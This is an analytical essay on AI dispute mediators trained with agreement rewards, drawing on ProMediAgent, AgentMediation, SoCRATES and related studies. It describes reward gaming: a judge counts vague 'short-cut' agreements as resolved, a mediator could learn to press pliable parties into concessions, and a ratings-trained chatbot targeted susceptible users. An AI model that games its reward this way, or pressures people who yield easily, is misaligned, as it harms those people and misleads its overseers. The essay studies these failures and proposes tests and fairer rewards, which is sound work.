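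A reputation for honesty may restore some credibility. *The Honest Broker* considers mediators who tell each side whether it can trust the other. A mediator who wants only cooperation would vouch for everyone, so nobody would believe the mediator. But if parties stop hiring a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats, the mediator has a reason to be truthful. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a desire to preserve such a reputation can make up for limited bias or indifference to the terms. An AI mediator that handled thousands of disputes would have a reputation to protect, but a training reward that ends with each settlement gives it no reason to care about the next dispute.

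Another objection is that the mediator may have no reliable information to report. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, point out that a party with a reason to mislead its opponent has the same reason to mislead a mediator who will pass the message on. They prove that, when each side is uncertain about the other's costs or resolve, a mediator who learns only from the parties cannot achieve anything that direct talks could not. In their analysis of international disputes, they likewise find no significant effect from mediators who only relay information and have no independent source of it. An AI mediator that knows only what the parties type would have the same limitation, because A could exaggerate its threshold to the mediator as easily as to B.

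The result is different when the parties are uncertain which side would win a fight. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show that a mediator seeking only peace can then help, provided it sometimes gives up. In their model, a weak party is tempted to claim strength to get a better settlement. The mediator speaks to each side in confidence, and when both claim to be strong, it sometimes quits, which leads to war. This makes lying risky enough that weak parties admit their weakness, and the overall chance of peace rises.

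An agreement reward could in principle teach a mediator to quit in this way, since quitting raises the average number of deals. But this would require the parties in training to learn from the mediator's behaviour and become more honest. If the simulated parties never change, the mediator loses a reward each time it abandons a negotiation, and training will discourage it from quitting.

People may not respond as the theory predicts either. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model of Hörner and colleagues with pairs of participants who had to share a resource. In one version, a computer mediated using the plan that is best in theory. Participants were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they reached peace no more often than in direct talks. The plan depends on strong parties accepting an equal split without knowing whether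 their opponent is weak, and even a little dishonesty gives them reason to refuse.

### What a mediator would need in order to learn this

A mediator in training does not know in advance that B yields four times as readily as A. If the demands are numbers, it can press each party once and then keep pressing whichever moved further. In the invented dispute, this rule leads to a settlement of 69–31 after six turns and earns 0.53, not far below the 0.59 it would earn by pressing B from the start.

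In disputes without numbers, the parties' wording shows how pliable they are. Wei and colleagues sort the parties' messages into four states, from denying all responsibility to explicitly accepting a resolution. Expressions such as "negotiable" are signs of the third state, in which a party accepts mediation but argues about details. A language model with 14 billion parameters scored above 80 out of 100 at assigning these labels, measured against the majority vote of eight people. A mediator that reads the same messages could probably tell who is ready to yield.

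The parties in training must also differ in how readily they yield. If everyone yields equally, the mediator gains nothing by choosing between them. If tenants always yield and landlords never do, it may learn to press tenants, and would then press a tenant who was neither pliable nor in the wrong. With a varied mix, the mediator gains more by responding to how each party behaves, as the chatbot trained on user ratings did when it learned to target susceptible users.

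The mediator must also vary its approach to similar disputes. If it always alternated between A and B, it would earn 0.43 every time and never discover that pressing B was faster. Small random variations are enough. A run with an extra turn for B tends to finish sooner and earn more, so training makes that choice more likely, and the mediator can drift towards B without ever trying to press only B. If delay doesn't reduce the reward and every run ends in a deal, all runs earn the same, so training has no reason to favour pressing B.

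The design of the system built by Wei and colleagues also makes it harder for the mediator to learn to press the pliable party. Reinforcement learning in 1,000 practice dialogues trained only a small component that chooses among 11 strategies, such as citing the law or asking a party to see the other's point of view. A separate language model, which this training did not change, writes the message and so largely determines whom it addresses. The reward could therefore make the mediator favour tactics that work on pliable parties, but could not directly teach it to address them more often. If a developer instead trained one model to write the whole message, the reward would also reinforce its choices of whom to press.

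## Mediation systems trained and scored on agreement

Wei and colleagues trained a mediator, ProMediAgent, with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of test disputes it resolved from 76.9% to 90.7%. It learned from a language model's judgment of whether the parties had settled, whereas some other mediators learn from people's approval of statements written for a group. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it pressured parties who give in easily. Their results do offer some evidence of the kind of agreement it learned to reach, and their scoring method shows how a measure of progress can fail to detect such pressure.

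### How ProMediAgent learned

The 972 cases came from 15 published books on mediation, which describe them in many formats. Wei and colleagues used a chain of language models to rewrite each case as a dialogue. One model extracted the participants and the terms they agreed on, and another wrote a conversation that led to that agreement. The dialogues average about 18 messages, with three or four participants besides the mediator. Because every dialogue was written to lead to a settlement, a system trained on them could learn little about disputes in which a party should refuse to settle.

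The planner, the small component that chooses the mediator's strategy, first learned to imitate these dialogues. It then practised on simulated disputes, which ran as follows:

1. Language models played the parties, each with a profile that gave its identity, situation and claims. Another model decided who spoke next.
2. On the mediator's turn, the planner read the dialogue and chose one of its 11 strategies. One is to praise a party for being reasonable. Another, "strategic ambiguity", plays down the question of who was right.
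3. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, turned the strategy into a message.
4. The judge model rated the situation several times, and the software averaged the resulting scores.
5. The talks ended when the judge found a resolution or when they reached the 20-turn limit.

The choice of strategy mattered a great deal. A planner that chose strategies at random resolved only 67.7% of disputes, even with the same model writing the messages.

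The judge's four ratings, from worse to resolved, measure only how close the dispute is to a resolution. A settlement that meets both parties' claims and one in which the claimant simply gives up can both count as resolved. Testing used the same kind of judge as training, so a mediator that had learned to get high ratings from the judge without settling the dispute would also have done well in the tests. Eight experienced human mediators assessed whether some disputes had ended in a resolution, but they read dialogues led by Qwen2.5-14B, a model without this training.

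### Agreements that settle too little

Wei and colleagues describe a problem of this kind, which they call Short-cut Resolution. The mediator gets a superficial agreement that satisfies the judge, and the talks end before the mediator has dealt with everyone's claims.

In the paper's example, two cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog on a walk. She picked up the dog and kicked the cats, which then bit and scratched her legs. Mr Li, the cats' owner, says he will take only partial responsibility. Mrs Qiu says she will compromise but needs her costs covered fairly. The mediator replies that Mr Li bears the main responsibility and that both have agreed to work it out together, but doesn't name a sum. The dialogue still earned the full reward of 1.0.

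This is a single case study, and Wei and colleagues do not say how often shortcuts occur. The mediator in the example was ChatGPT, not ProMediAgent, and it had been instructed to reason about its strategy but not trained on this reward. The example therefore shows that the judge can wrongly count a vague promise as a settlement, but not that training teaches a mediator to exploit this error.

ProMediAgent's own dialogue about the cats, which the researchers present as the complete resolution, is only slightly more specific. Mrs Qiu begins by demanding that Mr Li pay all her medical costs and ends by accepting "part of the costs", with no amount specified. If she was entitled to all of them, the mediator settled the dispute by getting her to give up part of a valid claim.

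The average results say more about what training changed. Wei and colleagues label their four states of a party's attitude from 0 (denial) to 3 (acceptance). Their Mean Attribute Difference, or MAD, is the average change in these labels:

MAD = (1/N) × Σ [ (1/P) × Σ (final label − first label) ]

The inner sum runs over the P parties to one dispute and the outer sum over the N disputes. The highest possible score is 3.

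| Mediator | Disputes resolved | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent before any training | 68.9% | 0.803 |
| After imitation | 76.9% | 0.967 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with AI feedback | 76.7% | 1.086 |

Imitation raised the number of disputes resolved by 8 per hundred and MAD by 0.164. Reinforcement learning raised the number resolved by nearly 14 per hundred but MAD by only 0.022. If that rise in MAD came entirely from the newly resolved disputes, their parties moved on average 0.16 of a label further than before. ProMediAgent may have learned to close disputes in which the parties had already moved toward agreement, or to produce vaguer agreements that the judge still accepted, and the averages fit both explanations.

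The last row of the table shows Qwen2.5-7B, which also writes ProMediAgent's messages, with feedback from an AI model in its prompt and no training. It changed the parties' attitudes more than ProMediAgent did but resolved fewer disputes. Wei and colleagues attribute ProMediAgent's lower MAD to the reward, which contains no explicit signal about attitudes.

### Why an average can hide the pliable party

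MAD does expose the short cut in the cat dispute, scoring ChatGPT's dialogue 1.5 and ProMediAgent's 3.0. Across the dialogues that the human mediators assessed, MAD scores also correlated at 0.74 with their judgments of whether the dispute was resolved. But the mediators were judging resolution too, so the correlation does not show that MAD detects unfair pressure.

MAD is an average over the parties, so it can rise when only a pliable party moves. Suppose three neighbours quarrel over a damaged wall, and each starts by denying responsibility. If one gives in completely and the others do not move, the changes are 3, 0 and 0. The average is 1.0, slightly higher than ProMediAgent's average of 0.989.

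Something similar happened in ChatGPT's dialogue about the cats. In the last labelled messages, Mrs Qiu is at 2 and Mr Li is at 1. The average change was 1.5, so both must have started at 0, and Mrs Qiu, the injured party, moved twice as far as Mr Li, the cats' owner. The score would have been the same if their changes had been swapped.

One-sided terms can still get a perfect score, because the labels describe the parties' attitudes, not who pays. If Mrs Qiu had agreed to pay all her own bills, Mr Li would have had every reason to accept, and both would have ended at 3. MAD does limit the benefit of pressing the pliable party, because once that party has reached 3, the average can rise further only if the others also come to accept. But the mediator can win their acceptance by offering them the pliable party's concessions.

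Wei and colleagues' software records each party's first and last labels, so it would be easy to report the changes party by party and show whose attitude changed. Finding out who gave up what would require someone to score the terms, which neither the reward nor MAD does.

### Asking every party whether it accepts

AgentMediation, the simulation introduced in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, counts a mediation as successful only if every simulated party accepts the mediator's final proposal. It uses 330 civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. At the end of the talks, each party reads the proposal, reflects on its own interests, and answers that it accepts, rejects or is undecided.

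This rule stops a mediator from simply announcing an agreement, as ChatGPT did in the cat dispute, but it does not protect a party that accepts too readily. The researchers gave some parties a conflict style, such as competing or accommodating (here, putting others' interests first). They assigned each style either to one randomly chosen party or to every party. Satisfaction is scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over the parties.

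| Style | Success, one party | Success, all parties | Satisfaction, one party | Satisfaction, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 82% | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 54.2 | 53.4 |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 57.7 | 61.1 |

A single competing party cut the success rate from 82% to 29%. A mediator rewarded for its success rate could therefore earn much more reward by finding terms that the competing party would accept. Those terms would come at the other side's expense unless the parties could trade things they valued differently.

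When every party was accommodating, 97% of disputes settled, but satisfaction was slightly lower than when parties had no assigned style. The researchers call this Surface-level Consensus, meaning that parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The evidence for it is mixed. In a subset of 100 disputes, accommodating parties were much less satisfied than parties with no assigned style (47.2 compared with 56.8). But when the researchers repeated the main experiment with another language model, GLM-4-Plus, accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied (68.0 compared with 66.9). The judge's low agreement with legal experts on satisfaction is another reason for caution.

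The runs with one accommodating party come closest to showing whether being accommodating leads to worse terms. Average satisfaction in these runs was 54.2, almost the same as the 54.8 in runs without assigned styles. In a dispute between two parties, this could mean that little changed for either, or that the accommodating party's satisfaction fell by 10 points while the other's rose by about 9.

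AgentMediation saves the dialogues and the mediator's final proposals, so a researcher could check who conceded and on what terms, but its scores don't take either into account. AgentMediation's researchers also compared the proposals with legal experts' lists of the disputed points and relevant laws. This tests the mediator's legal knowledge, but a proposal could cite every relevant law and still divide the money unfairly.

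### Measuring how far positions converge

Two benchmarks give mediators credit for progress in talks that don't end in a settlement. One of them, *ProMediate*, uses six exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. A language model infers each party's position on each topic from its messages, rates the agreement between every pair of parties from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. A conversation's score is the average agreement over its last ten turns minus the average over its first ten.

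The table gives this change in percentage points. The generic mediator had simple instructions, while the "socially intelligent" one first diagnosed what was blocking the talks and then chose a strategy to address it.

| Style of all parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
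| None assigned | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator added about 4 points both when the parties accommodated one another and when they competed. When the parties were avoidant, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The researchers also rated how well each intervention addressed the parties' problems, and found no correlation between this rating and the trend in consensus just afterwards. Consensus often fell after a highly rated intervention. They suggest this is partly because stubborn parties reject even good suggestions, and partly because a good mediator brings hidden disagreements into the open, which they call constructive friction. A judge that rates the situation after every turn, like the one used to train ProMediAgent, might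 score such friction as a setback. Training could then discourage a mediator from asking a pliable party what it really needs.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, compare each mediated conversation with an unmediated one about the same dispute. They built 40 scenarios from real conflicts, ranging from hospital closures to international disputes. They kept a scenario only if the simulated parties failed to agree in all three trial runs without a mediator. If consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1, ends at U without a mediator and at M with one, the mediator's score is

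100 × (M − U)/(1 − U)

A mediator that raises consensus from 0.4 to 0.6 closes a third of the gap to full consensus and scores 33. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 34.4, the highest of the eight language models tested. The two models that spoke most often, on nearly a third of turns, had the lowest averages, 19.9 and 15.7.

Comparing the mediated conversation with an unmediated one prevents a mediator from getting credit for agreement the parties would have reached anyway. The ratings also seem more reliable than *ProMediate*'s, because the judge rates a topic only at turns that deal with it. Its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of two supervised graduate students, compared with 0.37 for *ProMediate*'s method.

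Scores fell both when the parties competed and when they were accommodating. Yun and colleagues take this to mean that mediators struggle with adversarial or one-sided conflicts. The lower scores with accommodating parties may have a simpler explanation. These parties may come close to agreement by themselves, and if they reach full consensus without a mediator, the mediator can score no more than zero. The conflicts were also not one-sided in the sense of a firm party facing a yielding one, because the researchers wrote the style into the background that all parties shared.

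Neither benchmark's consensus score shows who conceded, because a concession brings the two positions closer by the same amount whichever party makes it. In the invented dispute over 100 units, pressing only B would bring full consensus and leave B with 30 units. Pressing only A would also bring full consensus, but leave B with 50.

Both benchmarks contain most of the data a better measure would need. In *ProMediate*, each party starts with a ranking of the options on every topic, and in *SoCRATES*, each party has 100 points divided among the topics by importance. The judges also record the parties' positions as they change. From this, a researcher could calculate how much each party gave up of what it wanted, but the published scores average over the parties.

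### An experiment with human disputants

Simulated parties may not make concessions as people do. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played a buyer who believed they had received the wrong jersey and wanted a refund. Each side had posted a negative review of the other. They could settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

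The researchers randomly assigned each seller to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator consisted of two GPT-5 models, one to decide when to intervene and the other to write the messages. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

| Mediator | Disputes | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 52.7% |
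| None | 59 | 27 | 45.8% |
| Novice human | 50 | 21 | 42.0% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not show that either kind of mediator changes the agreement rate. Sellers' messages did express less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke than before, while the human mediators had no significant effect.

Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains, the total points the two sides scored according to their own priorities. When the sides care about different things, they can both gain from a trade, such as a refund in return for removing a review. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators in joint gains tended to grow with the scope for trades, but this trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).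 A walkaway counted as zero points, so higher joint gains could come from better terms, more agreements or both.

This experiment records the outcome on each issue and scores the seller and buyer separately. As the scope for trades increased, the AI mediator's advantage grew significantly in the sellers' scores (p = 0.04) but not in the buyers' (p = 0.16). This is weak evidence that the mediator favoured sellers, because the two estimated effects were similar in size. The researchers did not analyse which side conceded more or vary how readily the buyer yielded, so the results cannot show whether the mediators pressured parties who yield easily.

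The human mediators had an incentive close to an agreement reward. They earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties settled, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the settlement achieved, and no bonus if anyone walked away. The researchers instructed the AI mediator to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but did not train it for the task, so the experiment does not show what a mediator learns from rewards.

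The AI buyer may also have been harder to settle with than a person. Without a mediator, more than half of the disputes here ended without agreement, compared with roughly one in five in an earlier collection of human conversations about the same jersey.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues collected 98 runs of the jersey dispute with people on both sides and a novice human mediator. The parties settled in 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, which is not a significant difference. The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened. Among the half of the mediators whose timing was most like GPT-4o's, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% in the other half.

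No language model took part in these conversations, so the link may only mean that GPT-4o detects the same warning signs that attentive people notice. Hale and colleagues recorded whether the parties settled and how each side felt about the outcome, but did not analyse who conceded.

### A test that swaps the parties' temperaments

To test whether a mediator gets worse terms for parties who yield easily, a researcher could keep the claims fixed, swap which party is assertive, and compare the settlements. Since the claims would be the same in both sets of runs, a difference between the settlements could not be due to one party having the stronger claim.

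One of the court cases in AgentMediation would suit this test because its outcome is a single number. In 2009, Sun agreed to transfer the right to use a public flat to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and moved in, but they never completed the formal transfer. In 2023 the local government halted such transfers, and Sun sued to get the flat back. The question became how much Sun should refund. The mediators inspected the flat, studied the prices of similar homes and suggested 20,000 yuan per square metre as a reference price, and both sides accepted the proposed terms.

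In the test, simulated versions of Sun and Gong would have the same facts, evidence and reservation values in every run. Gong would hold firm and Sun would yield easily in half the runs, and they would swap temperaments in the other half. If settlements depended only on the claims, the average refund would be the same in both halves.

Some difference would probably appear even without a mediator, because a party that yields easily also does worse in direct talks. The researcher therefore needs to compare unmediated runs with runs that use the same mediator before and after reward training. The refunds below, in yuan per square metre, are invented.

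| Mediator | Gong firm, Sun yielding | Sun firm, Gong yielding | Average | Advantage of being firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Before reward training | 21,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| After reward training | 24,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |

The untrained mediator halves the advantage of being firm, while the trained one doubles it. A study that reported only averages would miss this problem, because the average refund is the same in every row. The deal rate and the final consensus could be identical too.

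A result like the last row would show that reward training had harmed the yielding party, but not whether the mediator had singled that party out. To find out, the researcher would also have to count how often the mediator addressed each party, warned it, and proposed cutting its demands.

Failed talks complicate the comparison. With one competing party, 71% of AgentMediation's disputes ended without success, and those that settled may have been unusual. If reward training raised the deal rate, the trained mediator would settle disputes that the untrained one could not, and refunds under the two mediators might differ for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore report the deal rate for each half and repeat the comparison with failed talks included, assigning each party in those talks its reservation value.

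AgentMediation instructs its accommodating parties to put other people's interests first, and a party that wants the other side to do well may be content with a worse deal. A fairer test would keep each party's goals and reservation value the same and change only how much it concedes under pressure.

A version with people could build on the jersey experiment. The AI buyer would have the same priorities throughout but be firm with some sellers and yielding with others, and the researcher would compare the resulting terms with and without a mediator. Although this would vary only one side's temperament, it would still show whether a mediator asks people to concede more when their opponent refuses to.

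## Rewards that count what each party receives

Swapping the parties' temperaments could show that a mediator gets worse terms for people who yield, but only after the mediator has learned to do so. A developer could discourage this during training by making the reward depend on what each party gets. This is practical with simulated parties because the developer can write a reservation value into each party's instructions and have software compare it with the final terms.

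### Four rewards for the same dispute

In the dispute over 100 units, suppose A's true reservation value, or floor, is 40 and B's is 25. If A receives x units, then

A's surplus = x − 40

B's surplus = (100 − x) − 25

A developer could turn these two numbers into a reward for the mediator in several ways:

- Sum: A's surplus plus B's surplus.
- Nash product: A's surplus multiplied by B's. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the deal with the largest such product as the solution to a bargaining problem.
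- Smallest surplus: whichever of the two is lower. Economists call this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.
- Floor penalty: 1 for a deal that leaves both parties at or above their floors, and −1 for a deal that leaves either below. It extends to both sides the penalty that Liu and colleagues used for their buyer.

Each pays 0 if the talks fail. The table leaves out any discount for delay.

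| B's floor | Deal (A/B) | Agreement reward | Sum | Nash product | Smallest surplus | Floor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70/30 | 1 | 35 | 150 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 | 60/40 | 1 | 35 | 300 | 15 | 1 |
| 25 | 50/50 | 1 | 35 | 250 | 10 | 1 |
| 35 | 70/30 | 1 | 25 | −150 | −5 | −1 |
| 35 | 60/40 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 35 | 50/50 | 1 | 25 | 150 | 10 | 1 |

When B's floor is 25, only the Nash product and the smallest surplus differ between the three deals. Both are highest at 57.5/42.5, where each party gets 17.5 units more than its floor. The sum is the same for all three deals because any extra unit for A comes from B.

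If B's floor is 35, the 70/30 deal leaves B worse off than no deal. The agreement reward still keeps its full value, and so does the sum, because A's gain of 30 more than offsets B's loss of 5. The other three rewards become negative.

The Nash product needs a safeguard such as the floor penalty, however, because two losses multiply to a positive number. The bicycle sale at 65 dollars, in which the buyer and the seller each lost 5 dollars, has a product of 25, which is higher than the 0 for walking away.

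The sum and the smallest surplus also depend on the scale the developer uses to measure each party's gains. If each of B's units counted as two points, the sums for the first three deals would be 40, 50 and 60, and a mediator rewarded for the sum would favour B. The smallest surpluses would be 10, 20 and 10. The Nash product would double in every row, so the order of the deals would stay the same. The Nash product therefore has a considerable advantage when one party cares about money and the other about an apology, since nobody has to decide how many dollars an apology is worth.

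When parties value things differently, all of these rewards except the floor penalty can favour useful trades. In the 2017 Facebook dialogue, the agent scored 10 and the person 6, while splitting the hats would have given them 5 and 8. The deal they reached has the higher sum (16 compared with 13), the higher product (60 compared with 40) and the higher minimum (6 compared with 5). Because these three rewards depend only on the terms of a deal, and not on how the parties reached it, any of them would have reinforced the agent's opening demand for books it did not want.

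### The cost in time and failed talks

A mediator rewarded for the parties' surpluses can still have reason to press the pliable party if delay reduces its reward. Suppose the developer multiplies the Nash product by 0.9 for each turn. Pressing only B then earns 89, and getting 10 units from each party earns 76. Alternating between the parties earns the most, 101, but leaves B with only 34 units.

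If the reward were the square root of the product, pressing only B would again be the best choice, at 7.2 compared with 6.6 for alternating. The square root ranks finished deals in the same order as the product but narrows the differences between them, so delay matters more. With a discount of 0.999, the mediator's best choice under either version would be to spend twelve turns on A and two on B, for a split of 58/42.

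The choice of formula also affects how much risk of failure the mediator will accept for better terms. Suppose it can propose 70/30, which both parties will accept 90% of the time, or 60/40, which A is more likely to refuse. Under the agreement reward, 60/40 is better only if both parties accept it more than 90% of the time. That threshold falls to 45% under the Nash product, 64% under its square root, and 30% under the smallest surplus.

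Failures also reduce the parties' total surplus. At a 45% chance of success, the 60/40 proposal gives them an expected total of about 16 units, compared with 31.5 for the 70/30 proposal. Moving from 70/30 to 60/40 raises B's expected surplus from 4.5 to 6.75 but lowers A's from 27 to 9. A developer who chooses the Nash product accepts this smaller total in exchange for B's gain.

### Exaggerated floors and unequal alternatives

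During training, the software knows the true floors. A mediator in use knows only what the parties tell it. If A passes off its floor as 60, the total surplus appears to be 15 units, and an equal split gives A 67.5 instead of 57.5. B receives 32.5 instead of 42.5. In general, the equal split gives A

(100 + A's stated floor − B's stated floor)/2

so A gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its floor. The earlier mediator, which chose the terms most likely to win acceptance, rewarded exaggeration at the same rate.

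Exaggeration can prevent a deal. If A claims 60 and B claims 45, the claims add up to 105, so the zone of possible agreement seems empty and the parties lose a deal worth 35 units to them. But this risk deters a cautious party more than a bold one, so it may not help B much.

Training could teach the mediator to be somewhat sceptical of what the parties claim. The Nash product calculated from the true floors is about 306 at a 57.5/42.5 split and 206 at 67.5/32.5, so the mediator would receive a higher reward if it could detect A's exaggeration. It could learn to do this only if the simulated parties exaggerated as real people do and left some clues.

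A truthfully reported floor can be just as troubling. Suppose B runs out of money for a lawyer, and its floor falls from 25 to 5. The equal split again gives A 67.5, because each party now gains 27.5 over its alternative. This split gets the highest possible score on both the Nash product and the smallest surplus. B's claim is as strong as before, but B gets 10 units less because it can't pay a lawyer. Rewards based on surplus measure each party's gain from where it would be without a deal, so unequal outside options carry over into the settlement.

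A developer could instead measure each party's gain against what a court would probably award. Someone would then have to judge the case, and a mediator has no authority to do that. Some parties would also accept less than a court award for good reasons, such as wanting the dispute to end quickly.

### A negotiator that dislikes unequal scores

Researchers have tested a reward that includes the other side's result on negotiators. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, returned to the task of dividing books, hats and balls and trained six agents, starting from the same kind of imitating network as in 2017. Half of them had an own-outcome reward. The other half had a "fair" reward adapted from a 1999 theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

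R = own score − 0.75 × (the gap between the two scores)

The partner's score affects the agent's reward only through the gap between their scores. When the agent is ahead, its reward is a quarter of its own score plus three quarters of its partner's, so a point for the partner adds three times as much as a point for itself. When the agent is behind, a point for the partner lowers its reward. A result of 3 for the agent and 8 for the partner earns −0.75, which is worse than no deal. The fairness reward used by He and colleagues counted only the gap, so two low scores earned as much as two high ones with the same gap.

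Chawla and colleagues also varied the practice partner, which was either the imitating network or an agent that had already trained with that network on one of the two rewards. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides received zero points. Each finished agent then negotiated with about 100 people. The scores below count failed talks as zero.

| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Walk-aways |
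|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitating network | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own score | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Own score | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitating network | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The fair reward kept walk-aways low with every practice partner. It also raised the people's average score from 5.16 to 5.73, with no significant difference in the agents' scores. The selfish agents earned more in completed deals (6.79 compared with 6.28), but they lost this advantage through failed talks.

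Surprisingly, human partners of the selfish agent that had practised with another selfish agent scored more than those of any other agent, and more than the agent itself. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to make concessions because its uncompromising practice partner exposed it to the consequences of failure. In one dialogue, the person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent gave up the book, worth 2 points to it, and took a ball and two hats worth 7. Together they scored 17 of the 18 points available.

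Changing the practice partner may therefore help as much as changing the reward, at least with walk-aways and scores. But people were still significantly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. Training against a mixture of partners might have worked better still, but it became unstable when the researchers tried it.

In conversations between agents, two of the selfish agents also tended to exploit the fair ones, so a company that used a fair negotiator might be represented by an agent that gives in too easily. A mediator has no share of its own to lose, so this kind of reward is safer for a mediator than for a negotiator. However, Chawla and colleagues did not train any mediators.

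Some benchmarks for negotiators now also measure more than whether the parties reach a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with nine settings, including deception and monopoly, that scores agents with measures from utility theory.

### Choosing statements by predicted approval

The most direct test of the sum, the product and the minimum comes from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a study of political disagreement. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A second model used each person's written opinion to predict how far that person would agree with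 each statement. Software combined the predictions into one score per statement and chose the statement with the highest score.

If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and n is the number of people, the score is

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

The number α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0, the score is the average, which gives the same ranking as the sum. As α approaches 1, the score approaches the nth root of the product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest individual score. The formula has no floors, so it measures how much people approve of a statement, not how much better off the statement leaves them.

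The main version used the average. On questions that divided a group, it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same drafting model's first draft without this selection. People also preferred the best of the chosen statements to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions had not been trying to find a consensus.

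The researchers tested whether the statements depended on the people in the group by drafting some statements from the opinions of only three or four of the five members, without telling anyone. Those left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same as the others did. A party whose views never reach the mediator can therefore expect worse terms, even if everyone finds the document well written.

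The choice between the average, the product and the minimum made no reliable difference. Statements chosen by the minimum did not please the least satisfied member any more than those chosen by the average. In the one comparison where the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, they pleased that member less. Bakker and colleagues think that choosing by the average already helps the least satisfied members, so the other formulas can add little.

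In one of their examples, three of four people opposed a ban on smoking at home, and the fourth wanted one. The chosen statement rejected the ban but supported one in public places. On the seven-point scale, the four rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. The first-draft statement, which proposed a ban only in homes with children, received 4, 6, 2 and 4. The chosen statement had both the higher average and the higher minimum, although it sided with the majority against a home ban.

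Prediction errors may also have contributed. The minimum depends on the prediction for a single person, so one error can change which statement wins, while the average spreads errors over the whole group. The null result may not carry over to disputes about money, because changing how 100 units are split gives A more only by giving B less, whereas one statement can please everybody more than another.

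Rewards based on approval can favour whoever is harder to please. Suppose a statement that favours A gets a 7 from A and a 5 from B, while a balanced one gets a 4 from A and a 6 from B. B prefers the balanced statement, but because B approves of almost anything, the first statement has the higher average, product and minimum. A mediator trained on any of these formulas would be rewarded for satisfying A at B's expense, even with the minimum, which is meant to protect the worst-off party.

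### Counting rankings

One answer is to count only the order in which people rank the options. In the example above, B's preference for the balanced statement would then carry the same weight as A's preference for the other. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), works this way. One language model drafts statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated ranked-choice election with one equal vote per person. Group members privately criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects a revised version.

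The experiments included 5,734 people. In 75 groups of six, one member chosen at random acted as the mediator and earned a bonus for each statement that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. These human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism.

The treatment of minorities matters most for pliable parties. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line between agreement and disagreement with the question. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticism. People who objected to the first draft thus gained influence over the second. Asking everyone for criticism might help a quiet minority, but someone who seldom objects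 gains less from being asked.

The participants' own views shifted the other way, towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The proportion of statements that leaned towards the majority did not predict this shift, so the researchers attribute it to the statements' content. In their first main set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge.

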